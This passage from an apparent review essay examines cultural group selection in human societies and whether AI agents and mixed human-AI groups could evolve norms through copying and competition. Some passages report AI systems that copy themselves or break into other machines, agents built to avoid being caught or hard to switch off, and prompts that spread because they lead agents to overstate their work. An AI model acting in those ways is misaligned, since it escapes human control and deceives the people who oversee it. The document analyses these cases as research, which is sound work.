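Warfare provides the clearest evidence that norms affect which groups succeed. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, have no chiefs who can order men to fight, yet an average cattle raid on another people brings together 315 men, most of them not close relatives. Raids between ethnic groups account for half of all deaths among Turkana men. The raiders stay together because their peers punish cowards. Turkana men approve of raids on other ethnic groups and condemn raids on other Turkana territories, even when their own territory would share the spoils. The norm benefits the Turkana as a whole,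 as one would expect if it spread through competition between peoples.

Handley and Mathew (2020) tested the theory more directly in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. They recorded the norms and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans across four Kenyan herding peoples, including the Turkana. The more alike two groups were culturally, the more willing their members were to cooperate with each other. The theory predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler idea that people more easily trust others whose norms they know.

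The anthropologist Joseph Henrich cites another finding, from 17 camps of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Willingness to cooperate varied much more between camps than within them, although older models of group selection assumed the reverse. But all the camps belong to one people, so the differences could come from cooperative people choosing to live together, or from people adjusting to their neighbours, as easily as from norms that the camps hand down.

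### How long replacement takes

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast conquest and collapse could spread a norm. The share of clans that died out in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% across different peoples, with a median of 16.7%, as Turchin recounts in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. A clan typically died out when it lost a war and its surviving members scattered to live with relatives elsewhere. At these rates, a norm that helps groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

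A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose clans with the helpful norm never die out, a sixth of the others die out each generation, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a fifth each generation. The share of clans with the norm rises from one in ten to nine in ten in 24 generations, or 600 years. If the norm only halves the risk of dying out, the same rise takes about 1,150 years.

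Turchin doubts that much selection of this kind happened in New Guinea. The clans that fight each other mostly belong to the same people and speak the same language. Whole peoples rarely disappear, which is why the island still has more than 1,000 languages. If two clans have the same norms, one can replace the other without making any norm more common. So the estimate is better evidence that conquest is slow, even where war is constant, than that it spread norms. Turchin expects stronger selection on open plains like the Eurasian steppe, where single peoples repeatedly spread over thousands of kilometres.

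A process this slow could help explain why societies grew larger over the last 10,000 years. It can't explain norms that change within a lifetime, and it would be a poor model for engineering. The other two routes, migration and imitation, can be much faster and are the ones people might want to use on purpose.

### Institutions as work-arounds

If norms competed for long enough, they may also have changed human nature. In a group that punishes rule-breakers and refuses to marry them, people who are inclined to learn and follow rules will leave more children. Richerson and Boyd suggest that over several hundred thousand years this gave humans social instincts suited to life in a tribe. Large states and other complex institutions arose too recently for genes to have adapted much to them. Culture can act on genes in this way. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest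 milk. But nobody has yet found such clear evidence for genes that affect social behaviour.

In *Complex societies*, Richerson and Boyd argue that people have two sets of social instincts, an ancient set shared with other primates and a tribal set unique to humans. The institutions of a large society often conflict with both. Richerson and Boyd argue that such societies function because cultural evolution has produced "work-arounds", which manage the instincts without removing them. They tested this idea with data on the relative effectiveness of armies in the Second World War.

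An army shows how a work-around can operate. Most people will feel personal loyalty to a dozen companions but few feel it to a million strangers, so an army divides its soldiers into small units and joins the units through a chain of command and common symbols. Marching drill has little direct use in modern battle, but it seems to help by creating comradeship. ProSocial World's *Tribal social instincts gene culture co evolution and business* applies the same idea to companies, and describes much of management as an attempt to shape the norms of "quasi-tribal groups" so that they work better.

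This is the closest human model for a cultural overlay, because the institution changes what soldiers' instincts lead them to do without changing the instincts themselves. The overlay still depends on those instincts. A uniform affects people because they already care who belongs to their group, and the threat of disgrace keeps Turkana raiders in line because they already care what their peers think. The same instincts can work against the institution, as when a unit covers up for one of its own. Anyone building an overlay for AI agents would first have to find out which dispositions training has given them, and could not assume that these include shame or loyalty.

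### Traits that only a group can have

The models so far treat a group's culture as the sum of its members' behaviour, so a group is 80% cooperative if 80% of its members cooperate. Smaldino (2014), in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, argues that this leaves out many of the properties that help groups outcompete others. He calls these properties emergent group-level traits, and they are ways of organising members who do different things.

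In the firm with the noon rule, the rule lapses if nobody watches the queue, but no work gets done if all four members watch it. The useful trait is having one watcher and three others who respect the watcher's decisions, and only the group as a whole can have that trait. In an ordinary model of cooperation, help from one cooperator is as good as help from any other, but in the firm, extra watchers can't replace someone who does the work.

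An outsider who copies a firm's most successful member learns one role but misses the arrangement that made it useful. To imitate the firm, a competitor would have to copy all its roles and how they fit together. Smaldino therefore considers organised groups a different unit of selection from the groups in traditional models, where a group's trait is the average of its members' traits.

Nonacs and Kapheim (2014), in *Cultural evolution and emergent group-level traits through social heterosis*, reply that biologists can already explain such traits with existing theory. They argue that social heterosis, an advantage individuals gain from associating with others who differ from them, can maintain a mix of types without a new unit of selection. They may be right about the theory, but Smaldino's practical point still holds. A designer who wants a group's success to spread has to make both the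 group's arrangement and its members' behaviour copyable.

### Is copying a form of selection?

The best-known attack on this approach is the psychologist Steven Pinker's essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Pinker points out that most of the traits in question are cultural and do not come from genes whose effects add up to a property of the group. Natural selection works on things that copy themselves with random errors, and norms rarely work that way. When the British set up research laboratories on the German model, they saw what worked and chose to do the same. Pinker thinks calling this selection adds nothing to conventional history.

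Biologists who define natural selection by differences in reproduction can also argue that only conquest and unequal population growth involve it. Migration and imitation can spread a norm across a continent without any difference in how many children people have. Similarly, employees of a bankrupt firm usually find other jobs and have as many children as anyone else.

Henrich replies that models of cultural evolution never needed exact copies or random variation. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, which founded the field, 19 deal with continuously varying traits that people copy with any amount of error. In some early models, people also use their own insight to improve on what they copy. Such models require that some variants become more common than others for reasons the modeller can state.

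Henrich's answer is good enough for the proposal. An engineer needs the norms of successful groups to spread, and it makes little difference whether biologists would call this natural selection. But Pinker's objection matters for explaining why an institution succeeded. If people chose it because they foresaw that it would work, its success is evidence for good judgment at least as much as for a process that works without judgment.

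### Could reciprocity and reputation be enough?

Pinker also favours a rival explanation, that large-scale cooperation is a by-product of instincts for living in small groups. Our ancestors would meet almost everyone in their group again, so they benefited from returning favours and keeping a good reputation. People now apply the same instincts to strangers they will never see again. On this view, which its critics call the mismatch or "big mistake" hypothesis, competition between groups need not have played any part.

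Some experiments favour explanations based on self-interest. If people punish simply because someone has broken a norm, they should do so whether or not they stand to gain. But Krasnow and colleagues found that participants punished selectively, when it was likely to bring them better cooperation in future. Conformity is also weaker in the laboratory than early versions of the theory assumed. When participants in economic games can see what others earn, they tend to copy the highest earners, who are usually the most selfish, and cooperation falls.

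Henrich's main evidence against the mismatch hypothesis comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so anyone who punishes a low offer gives up money to do it. Researchers ran the game in a wide range of societies. People from larger societies with more market trade made fairer offers and punished low ones more readily, and in some of the smallest societies nobody punished at all. If people were generous to strangers only because they were still following habits suited to village life, those in small face-to-face communities should have been at least as fair and as ready to punish.

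Henrich also argues that reputation can sustain almost any norm, so it doesn't explain why a group has the norms it does. A tip of at least 10% is nearly obligatory in American restaurants but would seem strange in Japan. Concern for reputation explains why diners in both countries follow the local custom, but not why the customs differ. Competition between groups could help explain which norms become common. Group size also limits reputation because, according to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, keeping track of everyone's record becomes much harder as a group grows.

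Groups that improve their own norms pose a harder challenge for the theory. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their fishing grounds. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy it from a more successful village or adopt it after losing to one. Elinor Ostrom, who recorded the case, also found that groundwater users in California had negotiated their own rules for sharing the water. Those rules, however, later spread between groups by imitation, as neighbouring districts borrowed and adapted them.

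The rules a group makes for itself do not always benefit the group. According to the theory of self-interested enforcement, rules reflect what the parties involved want and how much power they have to impose it, so they serve everyone only to the extent that the parties' interests overlap.

Critics also point out that moral norms are similar across cultures. In a survey of 60 cultures, people everywhere approved of helping relatives, helping the group, returning favours and being brave. If punishment can sustain any norm, one might expect far more variety. Supporters can answer that groups with destructive norms disappeared long ago, but this is hard to test.

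### Culture or local conditions?

Differences in cooperation might also come from circumstances. People who need each other's help to survive have reason to cooperate whatever norms they grew up with. Lamba and Mace, among others, studied communities within a single society, where norms should be much the same, and found that cooperation still varied with local conditions such as population, need and social ties. Studies of food sharing find little sign that related societies share food in similar ways, as they would if they had inherited the custom. Sharing can also change within a generation, far too fast for the change to come from one group replacing another.

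These findings count most strongly against the version of the theory in which blind conformity keeps people cooperating against their own interests. They also show that a high *F* can mislead. Two villages may behave differently because one is short of water, and if the villagers swapped places, they might take up each other's habits. Selection between groups can spread a norm only if people would keep following it after such a move.

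Even so, local conditions depend partly on culture. Farmers and hunter-gatherers often live in similar environments, and their different histories explain much of why they live so differently. Farming then creates new conditions, such as stored food and permanent villages, that people adapt to. The African comparison that found strong inheritance in kinship customs also found direct effects of the environment, mainly on economic life. Inherited culture and the environment probably both matter, in proportions that vary from one norm to another.

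### What the proposal needs from human history

Richerson and colleagues believe that the alternatives can't easily explain cooperation in large human societies, but they admit that nobody has measured how much selection between groups contributed. The proposal needs only a mechanism that can work, so it doesn't depend on that measurement. Each step of the mechanism has good support in at least some cases: people learn norms from their own group, groups keep different norms for long periods, and others join or copy the groups that do well. Whether these steps originally made our ancestors cooperative will probably remain an open question for a long time.

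The first premise concerns behaviour that leaves a cooperator worse off than a defector in the same group, but the human case supports a less demanding process. In recent work, Boyd describes cultural group selection as competition between groups whose social arrangements are already stable because rewards and punishments make them worth following. The noon rule is such an arrangement if the penalty is large enough, and competition then only has to spread it to other firms. This is easier to achieve than lasting self-sacrifice, which suggests that a designer should first find a norm that members have reason to keep, and only then rely on other groups to copy it.

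## Whether AI systems and mixed groups evolve in the sense required

The proposal's third premise is that mixed groups have the variation, inheritance and differential success that selection needs. Inheritance looks like the easiest of these for AI agents, because an operator can give a new agent a complete copy of an old one's instructions. Employees who change jobs bring norms to the new group only from memory, and they forget a good deal.

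What the new agent inherits depends on what the firm does:

| | What passes on | What makes versions differ | What decides which version stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm changes its model | The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training | The supplier's choices in training the new version | The firm's view of price and quality |
| An operator reuses a successful prompt | The text of the prompt | The operator's edits | The operator's measure of how well agents do |
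| Agents rewrite their own instructions | Instructions, stored memories and tools | The agents' edits | The score or reward the agents work towards |

A new model changes the dispositions underneath the overlay, while new prompts and instructions change the overlay. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while running. They want regulators to ask whether any such system can "become a lineage". They would also require developers of high-impact systems to record the descent of prompts, memories and tools as well as models.

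Exact copying prevents the kind of learning errors that hurt cooperation in the example with two groups of 100, where cooperation lost ground once 5% of those who learned from cooperators became defectors. But selection also needs new differences, which exact copying doesn't supply. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model can reproduce with heritable variation if its environment runs, trains and samples from it, but a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. This is a minor problem for overlays, because people and agents edit instructions all the time.

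Operators can also copy whole arrangements of agents. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster ran an evolutionary search over scaffolds, the structures that combine several language-model agents into one system. When the search favoured safety, scores on safety benchmarks rose by an average of 79.4%, with no loss of ability. An adversarial version of the search produced scaffolds that were easy to attack, alongside gains in ability. A scaffold is close to what Smaldino calls an emergent group-level trait, because it belongs to the arrangement rather than to any one agent. Such traits are hard to copy among people, but operators can copy a scaffold because it is software.

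### Selfish machines or domestic animals

Hendrycks argues that AI systems in general will meet the geneticist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they will vary, inherit traits and differ in success. Inheritance doesn't require biological reproduction. For example, Google builds each version of Chrome on the one before, and rival browsers imitate Chrome.

Hendrycks worries that selfish AI systems will spread. By selfish he means that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. Likewise, a system that is awkward to switch off will stay in use longer than one that is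 easy to switch off.

He doesn't expect competition between groups to help, because he thinks a mixed group can beat an all-AI group only as long as its human members add something. He also expects AI agents to favour one another as kin, because they have much more in common with each other than with people. The kinship argument is weak for learned norms, because an employee and an AI agent who both keep the noon rule count as related for the spread of that rule. The argument about usefulness is harder to answer, and it depends on how much people will still contribute as AI improves.

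Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them very easy to meet. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. They argue that AI development is a marginal case because developers borrow from one another, make large jumps and choose changes with some foresight. They compare it to the breeding of domestic animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* judges domestication by who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs mate, and they remove aggressive ones. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. On this view, companies, regulators and customers have so far bred AI to be obedient and helpful, and it would become dangerous if it went feral, reproducing without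 human supervision.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in PNAS, *Evolvable AI*. It draws almost the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They think AI could soon move from the first to the second. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two of their reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. Imperfect control also selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

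PNAS also published a commentary by Boudry, who makes his argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He points out that chess programs far surpass every grandmaster but have not become harder to control. He also disputes one of the trio's main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions produce the next generation. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

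Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They concede that this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it could let evolution begin outside human control.

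In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He adds that deceiving people doesn't benefit a language model, because successful deception doesn't affect how often people copy it.

That answer works better for models than for overlays. Suppose the firm's operator reuses the prompt of whichever agent reports the most finished work. A prompt that leads agents to overstate their work will then spread until somebody checks, though nobody wanted it to. Here the number of copies does depend on whether the deception succeeds, even though a person controls every act of copying. Boudry would reply that developers retrain models when they discover such behaviour. Operators can likewise drop a bad prompt, but only once they notice the problem.

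Both sides agree that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, so the third premise doesn't depend on who is right about how close feral AI is. The proposal needs someone like a breeder to arrange which norms get copied. Feral AI would also satisfy the third premise, but it would make the fourth false.

### How fast groups could adapt

Agents that can revise their own instructions can adapt without being replaced by better-adapted competitors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust when its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the better-adapted lineages outgrow the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of themselves, test them, keep the best, and decide how many to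 try.

The model is similar to the one by Brennan and colleagues, in which a lineage grows fastest when the share *f* of its members that pursue a task equals the probability *p* that the environment rewards the task and not obedience to a rule. Otherwise its expected loss of growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

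Suppose *p* is now 0.8, but nearly everyone belongs to lineages where *f* is still 0.5. Their growth regret is 0.19, so a lineage with *f* at 0.8 typically gains on them by about 21% per generation. It needs about 36 generations to reach half the population if it starts as one in a thousand, and about 72 if it starts as one in a million. Lo and Zhao prove that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start.

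Learning removes this dependence on rarity. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between *f* and *p*, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03 in about 22 generations, even if nobody started with the right behaviour. Testing variants is faster if learning is effective enough. In the most favourable case, trying *n* variants raises the rate of adaptation by roughly 2 log *n*, so going from 10 to 100 variants helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. The gain levels off on hard problems.

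The replacement of clans in New Guinea was slow for the same reason the Darwinian case is slow. Human norms have also always spread in a Lamarckian way, because people pass on what they learn. The fishers of Alanya tested variants of their own rules over about ten years. AI agents could test many versions of a queueing rule against simulated traffic in a single night.

This speed is useful only if the agents test for the right thing. Lo and Zhao show that when agents evaluate variants against the wrong target, more search leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so it can correct the error, but this may take a long time.

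Selection between groups faces a serious difficulty because agents could rewrite their instructions every day, whereas firms grow or fail over months and years. If a firm scores its agents by the number of requests they complete, they may learn to take more than their share of the data service long before a more restrained competitor gains a visible advantage. The faster agents adapt inside a firm, the more their behavior depends on what the firm measures and the less on competition with other firms.

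### People and AI agents in one equation

A designer who wants to measure both processes needs an equation that covers people and AI agents together. Harré proposes one by extending the Price equation. He keeps the between-group term and splits the within-group part into four terms. With *w* for fitness, *π* for performance, *j* for the group, *h* for humans and *a* for AI agents, it reads

*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*ⱼ, *π*ⱼ) + E[Cov(*w*ₕ, *π*ₕ)] + E[Cov(*w*ₐ, *π*ₐ)] + E[Cov(*w*ₕ, *π*ₐ)] + E[Cov(*w*ₐ, *π*ₕ)]

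The last two are cross terms, which relate the fitness of people to the performance of AI agents and the reverse.

For a group of separate members, this doesn't follow from the original equation. In the firm, for example, both employees might hold back and earn 1 each, while both AI agents grab and earn 2 each. If payoff is used as fitness, and *π* is 1 for holding back and 0 for grabbing, the covariance between payoff and restraint across all four members is −0.25, so selection acts against restraint. But all four of Harré's within-group terms are zero, because the two employees are identical, as are the two agents, and covariance requires variation. His equation therefore shows no selection inside the firm.

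It leaves out the difference between the two kinds of member. If a share *s* of the group's members are human, its within-group covariance is

*s* Cov(*w*ₕ, *π*ₕ) + (1 − *s*) Cov(*w*ₐ, *π*ₐ) + *s*(1 − *s*)(*w̄*ₕ − *w̄*ₐ)(*π̄*ₕ − *π̄*ₐ)

The last part multiplies the gap in average fitness by the gap in average performance. In the firm, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = −0.25, which is the whole effect. This part matters most when people and AI agents behave differently and one kind is growing in number faster, as in a firm that is replacing its staff with agents.

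Harré's terms are correct if the individual is a pair, such as an employee and a personal AI assistant, and the pair's fitness and performance are the sums of its two members' values. The covariance of the two sums then expands into his four terms, and the cross terms measure, for example, whether employees with better assistants do better themselves. This requires the firm to keep, drop and copy each employee and assistant as a pair. Such a firm would be a step towards humans and AI functioning as one evolutionary individual, a future possibility described in Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. As long as a firm can replace an assistant and keep the employee, the version with separate members is better to use.

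### When every group runs the same model

Selection between groups requires groups that differ, whichever equation one uses, but many firms buy their AI from the same few suppliers. In the earlier example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, *F*, the share of variation that lies between groups, was 0.36, and cooperation needed an *F* above 0.2. If half the members of each group, chosen at random, are replaced with AI agents that run the same model and cooperate half the time in either group, the shares of cooperators move to 65% and 35%, and *F* falls to 0.09. *F* drops below 0.2 once such agents make up slightly more than a quarter of each group.

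If every group uses the same model, any differences between the agents of different groups must come from the overlay. Suppose each group's overlay tells its agents to do what most of the group's human members do, and the agents always obey. All the agents in the first group then cooperate and none in the second do, so cooperation is 90% in the first group and 10% in the second, and *F* rises to 0.64. Obedient agents can thus keep groups further apart than people alone would. But real agents sometimes misread or ignore instructions, and agents that run the same model will probably fail in similar ways in every group.

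An update to the model can erase these differences at once. Suppose agents make up half of each group and cooperate as often as their human colleagues, at 80% in one group and 20% in the other. The supplier then replaces the model for all its customers, and under the same instructions the new version cooperates half the time in both groups. The gap between the groups' average cooperation rates halves in a day, from 60 percentage points to 30. If a random tenth of each group migrated each round instead, the same loss would take between six and seven rounds. The update has the same effect as replacing half of each group with newcomers from a single outside source.

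A new version of an AI system can also change the overall share of cooperators before selection acts, which migration between the groups can't do because it only moves existing behaviour around. If the new version cooperates only 30% of the time, that share drops from 50% to 40%, and the drop isn't caused by any group's norms.

Boudry and Friederich argue that the more freely developers share improvements, the more their lines of descent mix and the weaker natural selection becomes. Firms can partly protect their overlays by testing instructions on a new model version before they switch. If firms switch at different times, they may also be able to tell whether a change in behaviour came from the model or the norm.

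### A closed firm, a franchise and a fork

A closed firm that trains its own agents and keeps their instructions secret is little affected by a supplier's updates. Its norms can stay different from its competitors' for years, and managers can copy a good instruction from one team to another. But those norms don't spread easily to other firms. Outsiders can see that the firm does well but not why, as with the bookkeeping of the Maine lobster fishers. They can hire its employees, who will remember some of the norms but are unlikely to bring the agents' instructions. Otherwise the norms spread only as the firm grows and its competitors fail, which has been the slowest of the three routes in human history.

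Copying is much easier in a franchise, where head office gives every outlet the same AI model, instructions and manual. A new outlet inherits the whole arrangement, including who does what. But outlets that follow the same manual hardly differ in their norms, so competition between them has little to select. An outlet near a railway station may earn twice as much as one in a suburb because of its location, in which case copying its habits would achieve nothing. Hendrycks's more exact version of Lewontin's conditions rules out such cases by requiring that the trait itself help cause the success.

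For norms set by the manual, the relevant group is the whole chain. All of a chain's outlets take these norms from one manual, much like a group descended from a single founder, so nearly all the variation in them lies between chains. But there may be only a handful of chains, and cooperation in Traulsen and Nowak's model needs many groups. Head office can create more variation by letting some outlets try a different rule, then put the most successful rule in the manual. This is selective breeding, so head office will end up with the rules that score best on its measure of success.

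An open-source project comes closest to having everything the process needs. Anyone can fork it, copying the whole project and developing the copy separately. If the maintainers store the agents' instructions and the rules for reviewing changes alongside the code, the fork starts with exact copies of those too. Its founders can then alter one rule, such as a limit on how many changes an agent may submit per day. Contributors can compare the two projects and move to the one that works better, like the participants in Gürerk's experiment who left groups that couldn't punish free-riders.

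The weak point is the boundary between groups. Forks can keep borrowing from each other, and the same people and agents may work on several of them. Someone who dislikes the daily limit can also start a fork with everyone else's code to escape it. Such a fork will fail only if it needs the contributors who stayed behind.

No single party controls which forks spread, either. In a similar argument against Boudry and Friederich, Müller and colleagues wrote that where anyone can download and modify a model or an agent template, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads, and this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that dog breeds, too, came from thousands of people who never coordinated, and that such varied tastes make it less likely that all lineages will turn out selfish. He may well be right about that, but the maintainers of an open project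 can correct only their own copy, whereas a franchise can withdraw a harmful rule from all its outlets with one new edition of the manual.

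## What happens when language-model agents copy success

Selection among AI agents can begin before anyone designs it, as users see whose agent gets more done and set up a similar one. Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of copying with no norms, penalties or votes to restrain it. The outcome ranged from middling to very good in small groups, but was bad in large groups in all three of the games they tried.

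### Copying with nothing to restrain it

They described each game to three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) and asked for a strategy in ordinary words, which the same model then turned into code. Half of the requests were for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half were for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". They collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game. Each strategy plays 20 rounds in the same group and can respond to how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones did.

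The population has 512 simulated users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation, the users play four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compares payoffs with one other user from anywhere in the population and may copy that user, according to the formula for payoff-biased imitation in the opening section. A user who copies adopts the other's model and attitude but draws a new strategy for that combination, since people can tell each other which AI they use but seldom know exactly how it plays. A few users also change model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations.

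One of the games is the public goods game from the opening section, again with *k* = 2. In the common pool game, the group harvests a stock that grows back, such as a forest. A restrained member takes half of an equal share, and a grabber takes a full equal share. If everyone is restrained, the stock recovers fully each round, but if everyone grabs even once, it is permanently gone. In the collective risk game, each member can contribute 1 or keep it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes.

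Welfare efficiency in the table is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Common pool game | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Collective risk game | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

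In groups of 64, Selfish users dominate every game. A single combination, GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish prompt, accounts for 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

The 23% in the collective risk game is higher than the 4% above it only because of how the scale works. The worst possible total in that game occurs when the group falls one contributor short, so that nearly half of its members have contributed for no benefit. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%, so the simulated users did no better than if none of them had contributed.

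Willis and colleagues mention a similar case outside simulations, in which AI crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of the sites offline.

### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably explains the better results in groups of four. A small group is more likely to contain only Collective users by chance, and if such groups do much better than the rest, other users will copy their members.

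This can't work for agents that contribute regardless of what the others do. Randomly formed groups favour unconditional cooperation only when it already benefits the cooperator (see the section on the Price equation). In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 gets back only 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

The simulations also provide some evidence that selection did not favour Collective users. In groups of four playing the public goods game, their share was 53% when payoffs had a weak influence on copying, 40% at the standard setting and 18% when the influence was strong. If selection favoured them, their share should have risen as that influence grew. It would be about half if payoffs made no difference.

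In the common pool game their share fell further, from 61% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 83% to 94%. Gemini users with a Selfish prompt had come to make up 87% of the population, and in groups of four their agents kept the stock in good condition. "Selfish" describes the prompt, and the strategy a model produces from it can still cooperate. In the public goods game, a typical Selfish strategy from Gemini starts by defecting. Once at least half of the group has cooperated, it may start to cooperate, and it continues as long as its payoff from doing so is at least 1 per round. It defects in the last round.

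Conditional strategies like this probably explain much of the result. Their effect is easiest to see with a strict rule, under which a member cooperates in the first round and after that only if all the others cooperated in the round before. Of the simple rules that Willis and colleagues used for comparison, this one is closest to Gemini's Collective strategies in the public goods game. Four members who follow it earn 2 each per round, or 40 each over the whole game. Someone who always defects in a group with three of them gets 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, because the others stop cooperating, for a total of 21.5.

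A strict cooperator grouped with three other strict cooperators earns 18.5 more than a defector would in its place. With any other groupmates, it loses only 0.5, in the first round. Because the gain is so much larger than the loss, strict cooperators earn more than defectors on average once they make up about 30% of the population, even though the chance of getting three suitable groupmates is then below 3%. In groups of 64, they earn more only if they make up over 95% of the population.

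Judged by payoffs within and between groups, Willis and colleagues are right to call this group selection. In mixed groups, defectors finish ahead of strict cooperators, and strict cooperation spreads only because groups made up entirely of strict cooperators do so much better than the others. But these groups do better only because their members play repeatedly and stop cooperating when others stop. *CoopEval* finds that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* starts from a theory consistent with this, in which repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation only in combination.

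The other two games differ in how much a lone defector gains. In the common pool game, suppose one member always grabs and the rest always show restraint. In a group of four, the grabber earns only about 46 over 20 rounds because grabbing depletes the stock, compared with 40 for each member of a fully restrained group. In a group of 64, the stock hardly shrinks and the grabber earns about 79. An agent therefore gains much less by grabbing in the small group, even if nobody retaliates.

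In the collective risk game, a contribution changes the outcome only when the group is otherwise exactly one contributor short of the required half. It benefits the contributor on average only if this happens more than half the time. If the members of a group of four contribute independently, the chance of this is never above 44%, and in a group of 64 it is never much above 10%. The members would need to agree on who contributes, but they can't communicate. Collective strategies also contribute too much in this game. Contributions beyond the required half achieve nothing, so a Selfish agent can then stop contributing without harming the group and earn more than the agents that still contribute.

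### Copying within one table

Users in these simulations compare themselves with the whole population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the whole population is a single group. Its game also involves a collective risk, but with adjustable stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. Split equally, the target requires 2 units per player per round. Within a game, players who contribute less have a higher expected payoff than those who contribute more, whether or not the group reaches the target, unless the catastrophe is certain.

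The experiment mixed five models in pairs, in every proportion, and used the measured payoffs to simulate imitation. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which tends to pay its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, the models favoured by copying reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, split into randomly formed groups, copying at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always pays exactly its share.

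These payoffs from actual games between language models fit the opening section's two-firm example, where the effect of copying depended on whom members compared themselves with. They don't isolate this effect, because a larger population also changes which combinations of models meet. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at only seven or eight agents, so a little contact with outsiders may be enough to cause it.

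Huynh and colleagues also cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that bears directly on the proposal's first premise. Prompts that evolved under selection between individuals collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial.

### How much depends on the model and the game

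Research on this began with a more hopeful result. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a donor game. In each round, an agent gives some of its resources to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Partners never meet twice, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. Each donor sees what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on up to three rounds back. After twelve rounds, the richest half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice, write their own, and join the survivors for the next generation. The experiment runs for ten generations.

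Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations. Those running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and those running GPT-4o donated less. Letting agents spend resources to punish a partner helped the Claude agents, which hardly ever did so, and hurt the Gemini agents, which punished in 14% of encounters.

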